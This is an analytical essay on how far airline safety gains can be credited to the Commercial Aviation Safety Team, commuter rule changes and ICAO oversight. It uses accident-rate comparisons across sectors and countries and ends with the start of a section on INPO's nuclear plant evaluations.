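American airlines had 13 major fatal accidents between July 1994 and January 1997, which killed 841 people. A White House commission then set a goal of cutting the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent in ten years, which became the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's target. AeroSafety World (2007), in an article by an FAA analyst who took part, describes how the team worked:

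1. Analysts reconstructed well-documented crashes of one type, such as ten terrain crashes, and looked for the problems in each.
2. They listed possible remedies and scored how effective each would be. They found 106 for terrain crashes and 292 for loss of control.
3. A second group asked whether each remedy was affordable, practical, quick enough and acceptable to the public, and combined the best into projects.
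4. A permanent group estimated how much each project would have reduced the risk of every accident in the team's records, giving more weight to severe accidents.

Each crash is weighted by the share of people on board who died. A crash that kills everyone counts as one planeload, and one that kills a quarter counts as 0.25. If a project had a 60 per cent chance of preventing the first crash and a 40 per cent chance of preventing the second, it would have removed 0.7 of the 1.25 planeloads, or 56 per cent of the risk. Dividing planeloads by flights gives the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight, which the team calls fatality risk.

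The team estimated that its plan had reduced fatality risk by 73 per cent by September 2007, and that it would cost $540 million over 13 years and save more than $670 million a year. Both estimated benefits depend on how experts scored the projects against accidents from 1987–2000, so calculating the 73 per cent did not require data from later flights.

### Testing the 83 per cent claim

The better-known figure is a fall of 83 per cent in American fatality risk from 1998 to 2008. FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* confirms the number but attributes it to the team's work "along with new aircraft, regulations, and other activities". NHTSA (2016), from the American road safety agency, shares the credit in the same way. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* instead credits the team alone, saying it achieved the reduction "by implementing the most promising safety enhancements".

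Other measures show smaller falls. *Fatal Airplane Crashes Drop 65 Percent* (Occupational Health & Safety, 2007) reports that the fatal accident rate fell by about 65 per cent in the ten years to September 2007. Comparisons between single years depend heavily on the years chosen. Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures show 6.470 deaths per 100 million aircraft miles in 1996, 0.015 in 1998 and 0.037 in 2008. The death rate fell by 99 per cent from 1996 to 2008 but more than doubled from 1998 to 2008. The 83 per cent figure must rely on an average over more years.

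Regression to the mean explains only a little of the fall in fatal accidents. The government's wider safety programme used 1994–96 as its baseline, when there were 5.3 fatal accidents a year, according to *Safer Skies*, an article from the pilots' union ALPA. The average for 1987–2000 was about 4.4 a year. Returning to that average would have cut fatal accidents by about 16 per cent, far less than the actual fall.

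A bigger problem for the team's claim is that many of its measures came too late to have caused most of the drop in the American fatal accident rate, which had already reached its new low in 2000–04. The team did not accept its analysis of loss of control until December 2000, airlines had until 2005 to install map-based terrain warnings, and 25 of the team's 65 projects were unfinished in October 2007. Some training and procedures may have changed quickly, however.

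Terrain warnings alone could not have produced the fall either. Terrain crashes accounted for 19 per cent of fatality risk in 1987–2000, and loss of control in flight for 60 per cent. For the total risk to fall by 83 per cent, the risk from loss of control would have to fall by at least 72 per cent, even if every other kind of fatal accident disappeared.

In a rough comparison, American airlines did not improve noticeably faster than the world as a whole. They lost the equivalent of 43.9 full planeloads in 1987–2000. They lost 13.9 in 2000–2022, according to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team's *2000–2022 Fatality Risk Pareto* (2023). The annual rate fell from 3.1 planeloads to 0.6, or by 81 per cent. The worldwide risk of death per boarding fell by 84 per cent between 1988–97 and 2008–17, based on figures from the Flight Safety Foundation.

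This comparison probably understates the team's effect, because its measures spread abroad. China committed to 27 of them, and more than 12,000 pilots in the Americas took training based on the team's work. The United States also started with a lower risk, which may be harder to cut by the same percentage.

A better test would use the team's records to check whether each type of accident declined after airlines completed the projects aimed at it, compared with types the team had not yet addressed. But the 77 accidents in the team's 1987–2000 data fall into eleven types, and only loss of control in flight, with 33 accidents, was common enough to give this test much chance of detecting a moderate effect.

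## General aviation and commuter airlines as comparison groups

The safety team's records cover only airlines, so they cannot show how much safer flying would have become without the airline reforms. Private pilots and small airlines offer some evidence, because they flew in the same years with fewer of those reforms. If their safety improved just as fast, the reforms probably mattered less than supporters think.

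NTSB's *Statistical Reviews* define general aviation as all American civil flying except airlines, commuter services and air taxis. Most of it is recreational or instructional, but it also includes crop spraying, firefighting and business jets. FAA's *General Aviation Safety Fact Sheet* (2025) reports a fleet of more than 275,000 aircraft, over 90 per cent of those registered in the United States.

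Private pilots have the same regulator, accident investigator, airspace and confidential reporting system as airline pilots. But most of them fly without a second pilot, airline training rules, a company safety department or a dispatcher to check the route and weather.

### Half a century of both records

The table gives fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours. The rates through 1994 come from counts in *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1975-1996* and cover scheduled airline flights. From 1995 to 2009, the airline counts come from the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-9*, which includes charter flights. These counts exclude the four hijackings of 2001. The general aviation counts for those years come from the NTSB's *Accidents, Fatalities, and Rates, 1992 through 2011, U.S. General Aviation*. The 2024 rates come from the National Safety Council.

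| Period | General aviation | Airlines |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–79 | 2.02 | 0.054 |
| 1980–84 | 1.85 | 0.037 |
| 1985–89 | 1.68 | 0.043 |
| 1990–94 | 1.69 | 0.032 |
| 1995–99 | 1.40 | 0.019 |
| 2000–04 | 1.30 | 0.010 |
| 2005–09 | 1.28 | 0.010 |
| 2024 | 0.72 | 0 |

General aviation was already becoming safer before 1975. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-14* (2012) gives a rate of 3.27 for 1960 and 2.46 for 1970, though both figures include air taxis. Between the late 1970s and 2005–09, the general aviation rate fell by 37 per cent while the airline rate fell by 81 per cent, so the general aviation rate went from 37 times the airline rate to about 120 times.

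Private flying has improved faster since then. In 2016 its fatal accident rate fell below one per 100,000 hours for the first time in half a century, according to AIN's *NTSB* (2017). The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee's *FlySafe Flyer* (2026) calls the 2025 rate the lowest on record and estimates a rate of 0.52 for the fiscal year 2026 up to 24 August. The airlines' fatal accident rate was zero in 2024, but the Washington collision followed in January 2025.

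### How the scale changes the verdict

Difference in differences requires choosing how to measure change, and when the groups' accident rates are this far apart, that choice determines the answer. Suppose general aviation's fatal accident rate halves while the airline rate falls by four fifths.

| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | Before | After | Absolute change | Percentage change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
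| General aviation | 2.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | −50% |
| Airlines | 0.05 | 0.01 | −0.04 | −80% |

In proportion, airlines improved more. If their rate had merely halved, as general aviation's did, it would have ended at 0.025. The actual 0.01 is 60 per cent lower, and that 60 per cent is the estimated effect of whatever airlines had and private pilots lacked. Statisticians get the same result by subtracting changes in logarithms:

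(log 0.01 − log 0.05) − (log 1.0 − log 2.0) = −0.92, and e^−0.92 = 0.40

General aviation's fatal accident rate fell by 1.0 per 100,000 hours, 25 times the airlines' fall of 0.04. Subtracting general aviation's change from the airlines' does not give a valid estimate of what the airline reforms did, because it assumes that without them the airline rate would have fallen by 1.0 from 0.05, to below zero. The result is −0.04 − (−1.0) = +0.96, which would mean that the reforms added almost one fatal accident per 100,000 hours.

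The proportional scale at least gives a possible counterfactual, but it assumes that the airlines' accident rate would have fallen by the same percentage as the comparison group's. If private pilots halve their accident rate by no longer running out of fuel, there is no reason to expect a similar fall at airlines, where dispatchers and crews already check the fuel. The FAA lists fuel problems and accidental flight into bad weather among the ten main causes of fatal general aviation accidents.

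A third calculation compares the number of lives saved. With 25 million hours of general aviation a year, the example implies 250 fewer fatal accidents, or about 430 fewer deaths at the recent average of 1.7 per accident. With 20 million airline hours, it implies only 8 fewer fatal accidents, but about 300 fewer deaths at the 1975–96 average of 37 per accident. The two sectors are therefore much closer in lives saved than their accident rates suggest.

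### The comparison with real figures

In proportional terms, airline safety did not clearly improve more than general aviation safety during the first 15 years of confidential reporting and crew training. From 1975–79 to 1990–94, the airline accident rate fell by 40 per cent and the general aviation rate by 16 per cent. The airline rate therefore ended 29 per cent below the level it would have reached if it had fallen by the same percentage as the general aviation rate. But airlines had only 16 fatal accidents in the first period and 19 in the second, so the margin of error runs from 63 per cent below that level to 39 per cent above it.

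The next 15 years offer more support for the airline reforms. The airline rate fell by 68 per cent and the general aviation rate by 24 per cent. This left the airline rate 57 per cent below where it would have been if it had fallen in the same proportion as general aviation's, with a margin of error from 8 to 80 per cent. The period included the joint safety team, map-based terrain warnings and the FAA's deadline for crew training. But airlines also replaced many older jets during these years, while private pilots bought no comparable new generation of aircraft. The comparison cannot separate the effect of the safety measures from the effect of newer aircraft.

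Longer airline flights exaggerate the difference. The average airline flight lasted 1.29 hours in 1980 and 1.74 hours in 2009, based on Bureau of Transportation Statistics figures. That increase lowers the airlines' accident rate per hour by up to about a quarter, and longer trips lower a rate per mile in the same way. Measuring accidents per departure would solve the problem, but nobody counts departures in general aviation.

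### Why general aviation is a poor stand-in

General aviation's flight hours are uncertain. Airlines report their hours, but the FAA estimates private pilots' hours from a survey, which the NTSB's *Summary of US Civil Aviation Accidents for Calendar Year 2019* lists among its sources. The estimate rose from 25.5 million hours in 1998 to 29.2 million in 1999, then fell back to 25.4 million by 2001. The fatal accident rate fell by 18 per cent in 1999, partly because the estimated hours rose, while the number of fatal accidents fell by only 7 per cent.

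Published rates differ even for the same year. AOPA's *McSpadden Report* gives 0.68 fatal accidents per 100,000 hours for 2022 and 0.65 for 2023, a fall of 4 per cent. The FAA gives 0.90 for fiscal year 2022 and 0.71 for fiscal year 2023, a fall of 21 per cent. AOPA attributes the lower accident rate in 2023 to a significant increase in flight hours.

The same uncertainty affects the longer trend. From 2009 to the fiscal year 2024, fatal accidents in private flying fell by 29 per cent, from 275 to 195, but the rate fell by 48 per cent because estimated hours rose by more than a third. If hours actually stayed level, the rate fell by only 29 per cent.

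General aviation also shrank, from 38.6 million hours flown in 1979 to 22.2 million in 1994, while scheduled airline flying almost doubled. The pilots who gave up may have been the least practised, which would lower the accident rate, or those who remained may have flown less and lost skill. Many general aviation aircraft were decades old, and most carried a single pilot, with no colleague to catch mistakes. The aircraft's age and the lack of a second pilot distort the estimate only if their effect on risk changed over time, which it probably did because so much else was changing.

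Private flying also acquired safety institutions. The General Aviation Joint Safety Committee, a partnership between the FAA and private flying groups formed in the mid-1990s, has developed 46 voluntary safety measures. An FAA magazine calls the committee "a key factor" in the recent low accident rates. But the rate was 1.16 in 1999 and 1.32 in 2009, so there was little improvement in the committee's first decade. If the committee did help, comparing airlines with private flying understates what the airline institutions achieved.

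### Institutions that the comparison cannot test

A difference-in-differences comparison of percentage changes excludes anything that lowers both groups' rates by the same percentage. Suppose NASA's reporting system prevented a fifth of all fatal accidents in both groups. General aviation's rate would fall from 2.0 to 1.6 and the airlines' rate from 0.05 to 0.04, and the estimated effect would be zero even though the system had saved many lives.

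The comparison cannot test the FAA as a whole, the NTSB's investigations or air traffic control, because all of them serve both groups. The estimate would include only the extra benefit to airlines, not the benefit that both groups share. For example, the NTSB may learn more from an accident involving an airliner with flight recorders than from one involving a private aeroplane without them, and airlines may act on its advice more reliably.

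The comparison is better suited to evaluating crew resource management, dispatchers, company safety departments and airline training rules. But airlines had all of these at once, so it measures only their combined effect. Testing a single rule requires a group that resembles the airlines in most other ways.

### Commuter airlines after 1978

Commuter airlines are much more like large airlines than private pilots are, because they fly paying passengers on a schedule, usually between small towns and larger airports. Large airlines operate under Part 121 of the federal aviation rules. Commuter airlines flying planes with up to 30 seats operated under the less demanding Part 135, which also covers on-demand air taxis.

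In the late 1970s, flying on a commuter airline was at least six times as risky as flying on a large jet airline by any measure, according to Savage. In 1978 the FAA overhauled the commuter rules, adding requirements for pilot qualifications, training, maintenance and safety equipment. Safety improved dramatically afterward, as these rates from the NTSB's counts show.

| Fatal accidents per 100,000 hours | 1975–78 | 1979–82 | 1983–86 | 1987–91 | 1992–96 |
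|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commuter airlines | 1.01 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Air taxis | 1.16 | 1.11 | 1.11 | 1.08 | 1.31 |
| General aviation | 2.13 | 1.77 | 1.83 | 1.60 | 1.71 |
| Large scheduled airlines | 0.053 | 0.045 | 0.034 | 0.046 | 0.023 |

The commuter rate fell by 87 per cent, with a margin of error from 77 to 93 per cent. No other group improved nearly as much, so a general improvement in American flying cannot explain the fall. Longer flights do not explain it either, because the average commuter flight grew only from about 40 minutes in 1980 to 47 minutes in 1996.

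How close commuter airlines came to the safety of large airlines depends on whether risk is measured per mile or per boarding. Savage found that in 1992–96 a commuter passenger's risk of death was almost six times that of a large-airline passenger per mile, but only 46 per cent higher per boarding, because commuter flights are short. Commuter airlines also made fewer intermediate stops than the jets they replaced, and allowing for that reduces the extra risk to about 20 per cent.

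Organizations with quite different views on regulation all cited the same falling accident rate to support their views. The NTSB, which had recommended many of the changes, attributed the decline to "regulatory revisions and other actions". The Heritage Foundation's *Two Cheers for the Aviation Safety Commission* used it to defend the deregulation of the same year. The Competitive Enterprise Institute, which favours limited government, later cited it as proof that commuter airlines needed no further rules.

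### The new rules or the new aircraft

Savage's own "main explanation" is the aircraft. As traffic grew, commuter airlines replaced small piston-engined aeroplanes with larger turboprops, whose turbine engines drive propellers.

| Commuter airlines | 1978 | 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft with piston engines | 74% | 26% |
| Turboprops and jets | 26% | 74% |
| Passenger miles on aircraft with fewer than 20 seats | 80% | 21% |
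| Passenger miles on aircraft with more than 30 seats | 12% | 58% |

These shares put a limit on how much the change of engine could have achieved by itself. Let p be the share of flying done by piston aircraft, and suppose they crash k times as often per hour as turboprops. The fleet's accident rate is then proportional to

k·p + (1 − p)

Assuming piston aircraft went from 74 per cent of the fleet in 1978 to 26 per cent in 1994, that change alone would reduce the accident rate by 39 per cent if they were three times as dangerous as turboprops, and by 56 per cent if they were ten times as dangerous. Even if turboprops never crashed, the rate would fall by only 65 per cent. Turboprops probably flew more hours each than piston aircraft did, and if they flew twice as many, the maximum fall would be 75 per cent. The actual fall was 87 per cent.

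The limit is probably generous. Aircraft with more than 30 seats flew under the large-airline rules, so much of the new fleet in Savage's figures was outside the accident series it is supposed to explain. He also notes that most of the larger commuter airlines moved to the large-airline category after 1990, which makes the improvement among the remaining commuter airlines more remarkable.

So something besides the change of engine helped. The 1978 rules are an obvious candidate, but newer turboprops may also have been safer than older ones, and growing companies may have attracted more experienced pilots.

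The timing is some evidence that the rules helped. The risk had fallen by almost three quarters by 1983–86. If airlines had replaced their piston aircraft at a steady pace between 1978 and 1994, they would have been only about two fifths of the way through by then. But Savage describes the fleet only for 1978 and 1994, and airlines may have bought most of their turboprops early in that period.

Air taxis are the hardest case for the argument that the rules improved safety. They also operated under Part 135, but their fatal accident rate did not fall. If the new rules applied to them as fully as to commuters, the rules alone evidently did not make small aircraft much safer. But if the toughest requirements applied only to scheduled services, air taxis are a good comparison group, and their flat accident rate strengthens the case for the rules. Air taxi flying also shrank by more than 40 per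 cent between 1978 and 1996, perhaps because scheduled commuters took over the easier routes and left air taxis with the more dangerous work.

The training requirements also lacked detail. Ten years after the overhaul, GAO advised the FAA to set minimum requirements for commuter pilot training, such as hours or performance standards. The rules may still have worked by driving out the worst operators or forcing them to buy better equipment. In the second case, the rules and the aircraft would share the credit, as they do for terrain warnings.

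Better aircraft probably account for a large part of the improvement, but not all of it. The rules probably contributed to the rest, though there is too little evidence to say how much.

### The transfer to full airline rules in 1997

Commuter safety became a public issue again after five fatal commuter or regional accidents within a year. According to NTSB's *Commuter Category Airline Safety*, commuters still had twice the accident rate of the large domestic airlines when the board began studying commuter rules in 1994. The board recommended the same standards for both, and the FAA agreed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Same Standards Urged for Small, Large Airlines*. *Commuter and Large Air Carriers* (1995), a report for Congress, warned that the cost could force some commuters to cut services or close.

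In March 1997 the FAA applied the full airline rules to scheduled aircraft with 10 to 30 seats. Savage expected the rules to cover more than 98 per cent of commuter flying.

By then commuter airlines were already having far fewer crashes. They had seven fatal accidents in 1992, then four, three, two and one in 1996, according to the Bureau of Transportation Statistics' *Table 2-10*. The 1996 accident came in 3.5 million departures, while the large airlines had five in 8.2 million. Chance has a large effect on counts this small, but they left very little room for a visible improvement under the new rules.

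The transfer also made it impossible to judge its effect by comparing commuter accident rates before and after. Flying in the commuter category dropped from 2.76 million hours in 1996 to 0.35 million in 1998, and only aircraft with fewer than 10 seats remained. Their fatal accident rate in 1998–2002 was 0.49 per 100,000 hours, nearly four times the rate for all commuters in 1992–96. The rate was higher because the larger and safer aircraft had left the category, so it isn't evidence that the tougher rules made commuter flying more dangerous.

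Combining the two categories avoids this problem. Large airlines and commuters had 34 fatal accidents in 57.9 million departures in 1992–96, and 16 in 58.3 million in 1998–2002, again leaving out the hijackings. The combined rate fell by just over half. But half of the earlier accidents involved large airlines, which the transfer did not affect, and both groups may have been improving anyway.

A proper test would track aircraft rather than legal categories. It would compare commuter aircraft with 10 to 30 seats, which moved to the full rules in 1997, with those that had more than 30 seats and already followed them. The two groups had similar routes and engines, so the difference in how much their safety improved would be better evidence about the rules than the published totals.

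A comparison using commuter airlines would still need many years of data. Commuter airlines had 17 fatal accidents in 1992–96. If the full rules had halved the risk of a fatal accident, a simple comparison of the five years before with the five years after would have detected the change only about 40% of the time.

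## Government oversight and accident rates across countries

Testing whether regulators prevent accidents requires comparing countries, which differ in how closely they supervise their airlines. If oversight works, airlines from countries with high ICAO oversight scores should crash less often, even after allowing for those countries' other advantages.

### How ICAO scores a government

ICAO's auditors work through a standard list of questions, each based on the aviation treaty, ICAO's standards or its guidance. According to ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme*, every question belongs to one of eight "critical elements" of oversight, such as inspection, and to one of eight subject areas, such as pilot licensing. If a government cannot produce enough evidence that it complies, the auditors mark the question unsatisfactory. The score is

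effective implementation = satisfactory questions ÷ applicable questions × 100

A government that satisfies 420 of 600 questions scores 70 per cent. Correcting one more failure adds a sixth of a percentage point, whether the failure was a missing regulation or a lack of inspections. ICAO can also raise a score without another visit by checking documents at its headquarters. It can do this only for questions that do not require an on-site check, which are mainly about laws, rules and procedures.

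World averages from ICAO (2025) show that governments do better at writing rules than at acting on problems.

| Critical element | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Operating regulations | 65.8% | 74.9% |
| Government agencies and their functions | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Qualified technical staff | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance and tools | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and certification | 69.4% | 74.0% |
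| Inspection and surveillance | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety problems | 55.1% | 57.1% |

The smallest gain was in resolving safety problems, which is probably the element closest to preventing a crash. A country's overall score can therefore rise a good deal while its regulator remains slow to make airlines fix what inspectors find. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* also stresses that the audits assess governments, not airlines or airports, so two countries with the same score may have very different airlines.

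### American categories and European bans

Since 1992 the FAA has assessed whether governments whose airlines fly to the United States, or want to, meet ICAO's standards. It places countries that meet them in Category 1 and the rest in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country may keep their existing routes to the United States, under closer inspection, but may not add new ones or carry passengers under an American partner's flight number.

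The European Union has published a list of banned airlines since 2006. The European Commission can ban a single airline or every airline that a particular government licenses. Its evidence includes inspections of aircraft at European airports, ICAO's audits and information from accidents.

Because a crash can help put an airline on the list, banned airlines would have worse past records even if the Commission had no other insight into their safety. A fair test of whether the bans identify dangerous airlines would therefore use only accidents after the ban. Even then, a banned airline would be flying different routes, because it could no longer serve Europe.

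### The correlation with accidents

ICAO had audited 93 per cent of its member states by the end of 2010. According to an ICAO report from about that time, quoted by the Flight Safety Foundation, effective implementation "was shown to correlate with accident rates".

Spence (2013), in *International Standardization Compliance in Aviation*, found that countries complying with more of ICAO's standards had lower airline death rates. The result was statistically significant regardless of a country's wealth or the size of its airline industry. In a related paper, *International standardization compliance in aviation*, Spence, Fanjoy and colleagues (2015) used a negative binomial regression, a model for counts that vary more than a Poisson distribution predicts. They found that compliance, national income and population were all associated with deaths.

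The link held up in this check, which matters because wealth is the most obvious rival explanation. But a government can't estimate from statistical significance how many deaths it would prevent by raising its score ten points. A single crash can also kill many people, as the Air India crash did, so data covering many countries and deaths may reflect only a few dozen crashes.

Income and population are also crude proxies for the dangers of flying, because they do not measure the age of a country's aircraft, the height of its mountains or the quality of its runways. Two equally rich countries could differ in all three, and the one with newer jets might also have the better regulator.

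### What regional averages can show

ICAO asserts that strong oversight "helps prevent accidents", but one year of regional data is weak evidence either way, as its European figures show. According to ICAO's *EUR 2025 Annual Safety Report* (2025), the 55 states in its European region, which includes Russia and Algeria, had an average oversight score of 77.5 per cent, compared with 69 per cent worldwide. Yet the region had 2.70 accidents per million departures, compared with 2.2 worldwide.

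The high rate does not mean that European flying was unusually dangerous. Of the 25 accidents, six happened during ground handling, six were encounters with turbulence, and only one was fatal, the crash of an Antonov An-24 in Russia that killed 48 people. The fatal accident rate was therefore 0.11 per million departures, the same as the world rate, but a rate based on a single crash is almost no evidence about oversight.

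Europe's average score also fell by half a point from 2024 while its accident rate rose by 10 per cent, but this is weak evidence that oversight reduces accidents. Accidents rose only from 22 to 25, well within the range of chance. ICAO completed audits in just five of the region's states that year, so one or two poor results could have moved the average.

IATA groups accidents by the airline's home region rather than by where they happened. The rates below are 2021–2025 averages per million flights.

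| Airlines' home region | Jets | Turboprops | All aircraft | Accidents in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 5.37 | 14.40 | 9.37 | 7 |
| Former Soviet states (CIS) | 0.77 | 24.05 | 2.26 | 4 |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 1.25 | 7.31 | 2.02 | 5 |
| North America | 1.21 | 3.36 | 1.33 | 16 |
| Europe | 1.16 | 0.74 | 1.11 | 11 |
| Middle East and North Africa | 0.85 | 5.95 | 1.01 | 1 |
| Asia-Pacific | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 6 |
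| North Asia | 0.14 | 3.65 | 0.18 | 1 |
| World | 0.98 | 3.70 | 1.27 | 51 |

Some of these rates are based on so few accidents that they are almost meaningless. The CIS turboprop rate went from zero in 2024 to 64.86 in 2025 because of four accidents in about 62,000 flights. Africa's overall rate for 2025 was 7.86, but with only seven accidents, the uncertainty range is about 3 to 16. Fatal accidents are even rarer. In 2024, West and Central Africa had none and Europe and the North Atlantic had three, according to Travel News' *ICAO report shows drop in aviation safety*, but that difference is too small to suggest that West African governments supervise their airlines better.

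### Aircraft, airports and terrain

Africa's heavy use of turboprops is another possible explanation for its high accident rate, but a rough check using IATA's separate rates for jets and turboprops suggests that it explains only a modest part. The African rates imply that about 44 per cent of African flights are by turboprop, compared with 11 per cent worldwide. If each type of aircraft had its world average accident rate, this mix would give African airlines about 2.2 accidents per million flights. The actual figure is 9.37, more than four times as high. African jets alone have more than five times as many accidents per flight as jets worldwide.

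Those jets may be older, though, and the airports may leave less room for error. IATA found that airport facilities contributed to 16 per cent of all accidents in 2025. Solid obstacles near runways made several of those accidents worse. Countries also differ in terrain and weather, which regulators can't change.

Airports and aircraft are harder to adjust for than mountains, because oversight may improve both. A strict regulator can refuse to certify a dangerous runway or force an airline to retire a badly maintained jet. ICAO's audits cover how governments supervise airports and air traffic control as well as airlines. A researcher who adjusts for runway quality removes a rival explanation, but also removes some of the benefit she is trying to measure. If she doesn't adjust, she may credit the regulator with runways that a rich country would have built anyway.

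Poor oversight can also hide accidents. Investigation was the lowest-scoring subject area in ICAO's 2022–2024 audits, at 56 per cent. If governments with weak regulators fail to record some accidents, the true link between oversight and safety is stronger than it appears in the published data.

### Barnett's groups of countries

In *Cross-National Differences in Aviation Safety Records*, Barnett (2010) compared countries by level of development instead of by oversight score, again using the chance of dying on a randomly chosen flight. The world average was one in 3.0 million, but few if any countries were near it.

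The table's results for 2000–07 and 2008–12 come from Barnett's *Moving Up* (2013), and those for 2008–17 come from his later slides. The first two figures for fully developed countries are calculated from the ratios he gives. "Advancing" countries include Brazil, China, India, South Korea and Turkey.

| Chance of death per flight | 2000–07 | 2008–12 | 2008–17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully developed | 1 in 14 million | 1 in 20 million | 1 in 21.6 million |
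| Advancing | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 6.6 million | 1 in 7.5 million |
| Least developed | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 600,000 | 1 in 800,000 |

The results for 2000–07 puzzled Barnett because the Advancing countries were approaching Western incomes or life expectancy but had safety records closer to those of much poorer countries. He wondered whether culture was the reason, since surveys suggested that people in both groups were reluctant to challenge authority. The Advancing countries then cut their risk by a factor of 3.3 within a few years. Culture seldom changes that quickly, so the improvement counts against a purely cultural explanation. Better regulators, new aircraft or better training could have caused it.

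Barnett argued in 2013 that the Advancing countries had almost caught up. Per passenger boarding, their risk was only 1.1 times that of fully developed countries, and neither of his measures showed a statistically significant difference. But his published rates suggest that the two groups together lost only about ten full planeloads in the five years, too few to establish that they were equally safe. In data to 2017, the Advancing countries' risk was 2.6 times that of fully developed countries per boarding and 2.9 times per flight.

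China's exceptionally good record accounts for much of the progress that remained. Excluding China, the Advancing countries had 4.5 times the risk per flight of the fully developed group. Barnett responded by moving China and Eastern Europe into the safest group. This describes the decade more accurately, but adding countries because they have recently had few deaths probably makes the safest group look safer than it will prove to be. The 2022 crash in China happened after he made this change.

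Differences within the fully developed group were smaller than chance alone would produce. Any worldwide correlation between oversight and deaths must therefore come largely from differences between that group and the others, or among poorer countries. It cannot show that a rich country scoring 95 per cent is safer than one scoring 85.

### Airlines on the same routes

Comparing airlines that compete on the same routes removes much of the effect of terrain, weather, airports and air traffic control. In 1979 Barnett and two colleagues examined the fatal accidents of 58 large airlines and compared airlines with overlapping routes where possible. The 18 American domestic airlines differed in safety by less than chance would predict, while the 40 international airlines differed substantially. Large airlines from "Westernized" countries were generally safer than most from Latin America, Eastern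 Europe and the Middle East.

Some of the gap between countries evidently came from the airlines' crews, aircraft or maintenance, and not just from dangerous airports at home. Both oversight and money could have affected all three. The study also predates ICAO's audits by two decades, so it had no oversight scores to compare with the accident records.

The American result fits the idea that one regulator held all 18 airlines to a common standard, although they also flew similar aircraft and hired from the same pool of pilots. Small differences between airlines are in any case easy to produce by luck. Barnett (1997), in *World Aviation Safety Data*, discussed a "report card" that scored each airline as

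100 − 10,000 × (fatal crashes ÷ thousands of flights)

An airline with 400,000 flights in ten years scores 100, an A, if it has no fatal crash. One crash lowers the score to 75, a C, and two lower it to 50, an F. If every such airline had the same risk, one fatal crash per 2 million flights, chance alone would give about 82 per cent of them an A, 16 per cent a C and 2 per cent an F.

### South Korea before and after its downgrade

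Comparing a country with itself over time removes the effect of permanent differences between countries, such as terrain. South Korea seems to be a success for outside pressure. A Korean Air crash on Guam killed 228 people in 1997, and the airline lost two cargo jets in 1999. The FAA moved the country to Category 2 in August 2001 and restored it to Category 1 that December, after the government reformed its regulator. ICAO scored South Korea's oversight at almost 99 per cent in 2008. Barnett found that South Korean airlines had no passenger deaths from 2008 to 2012.

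But the improvement began before the downgrade. No passenger died in an accident on a South Korean airline in the four years before it or the four years after it, so comparing those periods shows no change. Comparing the ten years on each side gives two fatal passenger accidents before and none after. Even if the risk had stayed the same throughout, there would be a 25 per cent chance that both accidents fell in the first ten years.

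Korean Air also faced commercial pressure to change before the FAA acted, because Delta suspended their partnership in 1999. The airline brought in foreign managers and overhauled its pilot training. The FAA's downgrade cannot have started these changes, though it may have helped them last.

South Korean airlines' record for 2008–12 is also less conclusive than it looks. Barnett calculated that their death risk per boarding from 2008 to mid-2013 was below one in 75 million, including the three passengers killed when an Asiana jet crashed at San Francisco in July 2013. Three deaths at that rate imply at least 225 million boardings, or roughly 2 million flights at the average of 115 passengers for Advancing countries. If the airlines' risk had stayed at that group's 2000–07 level, they would have had more than a one-in-three chance of completing those flights without losing the equivalent of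 a full planeload.

In December 2024 a Jeju Air jet overran the runway at Muan and hit a concrete structure, killing 179 people. These were nearly all of the 185 airline deaths ICAO recorded in the Asia-Pacific region that year. One crash does not prove that South Korea's oversight had failed, just as the long period without deaths before it had not shown that the risk was negligible.

South Korea also illustrates reverse causation, in which accidents change oversight. A study that compared its 2008 oversight score with its accidents in the 1990s would count it as a well-supervised country with a bad record, while a study that used its accidents in 2008–12 would count it as strong evidence that oversight reduces accidents. To avoid this problem, researchers need to measure oversight before the accidents they are trying to explain.

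### Why safety improves after a downgrade anyway

Even correct timing does not remove regression to the mean. In a hypothetical group of 100 countries, each has 100,000 flights a year and the same constant risk of one full planeload lost per 600,000 flights, Barnett's figure for the least developed countries in 2008–12. If every crash kills everyone on board, each country would expect 0.83 crashes in five years, but about 20 of them would have at least two by chance.

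If the FAA downgraded those 20, their average would fall from 2.3 crashes in the five years before to 0.83 in the five years after, a drop of 64 per cent, even though the downgrade had no effect. Actual downgrades depend on an assessment of the regulator, not simply on crashes, so the distortion should be smaller, but it will occur whenever a crash prompts the assessment.

Researchers could correct for this by comparing downgraded countries with others that had equally bad records but were not downgraded. If both groups improve by 64 per cent, the downgrade had no effect. Comparing countries that ICAO audited early with those still waiting, in the period up to 2010, might be a better test, because ICAO was auditing nearly all its members and the audit dates probably depended less on recent crashes.

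Either test would need many countries. Suppose researchers found 20 downgraded countries of this size whose safety records had been typical beforehand, and the downgrades halved their crash risk. On average, these countries would have a combined total of about 17 crashes in the five years before the downgrades and 8 in the five years after. A standard test would detect that difference less than 40 per cent of the time.

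## How INPO and the nuclear regulator put pressure on plants

Some governments supervise airlines more strictly than others, so researchers can compare safety across countries. They cannot compare American nuclear plants in this way, because both INPO and the NRC have overseen all of them since the end of 1979. The evidence for dividing credit between the two therefore comes from how each puts pressure on plants, and from cases in which one acted before the other or both failed.

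### INPO's evaluations and grades

After the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill, a presidential commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling. *Changing Business as Usual* (2011), a chapter in the commission's report, describes how INPO evaluated each of the 66 U.S. nuclear sites every two years.

An INPO evaluation team had about 20 members: a third were permanent inspectors, a third were on loan from nuclear companies for 18 to 24 months, and a third came from other companies for that one evaluation. They spent two weeks studying the site's data, two weeks at the plant, and one or two more writing up and reviewing their findings. They watched crews handle emergencies in a simulator and checked whether managers corrected known problems. INPO avoided checklists, which encourage people to tick off items without much thought. The plant replied with a list of planned fixes,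 and INPO followed up most closely at weak plants.

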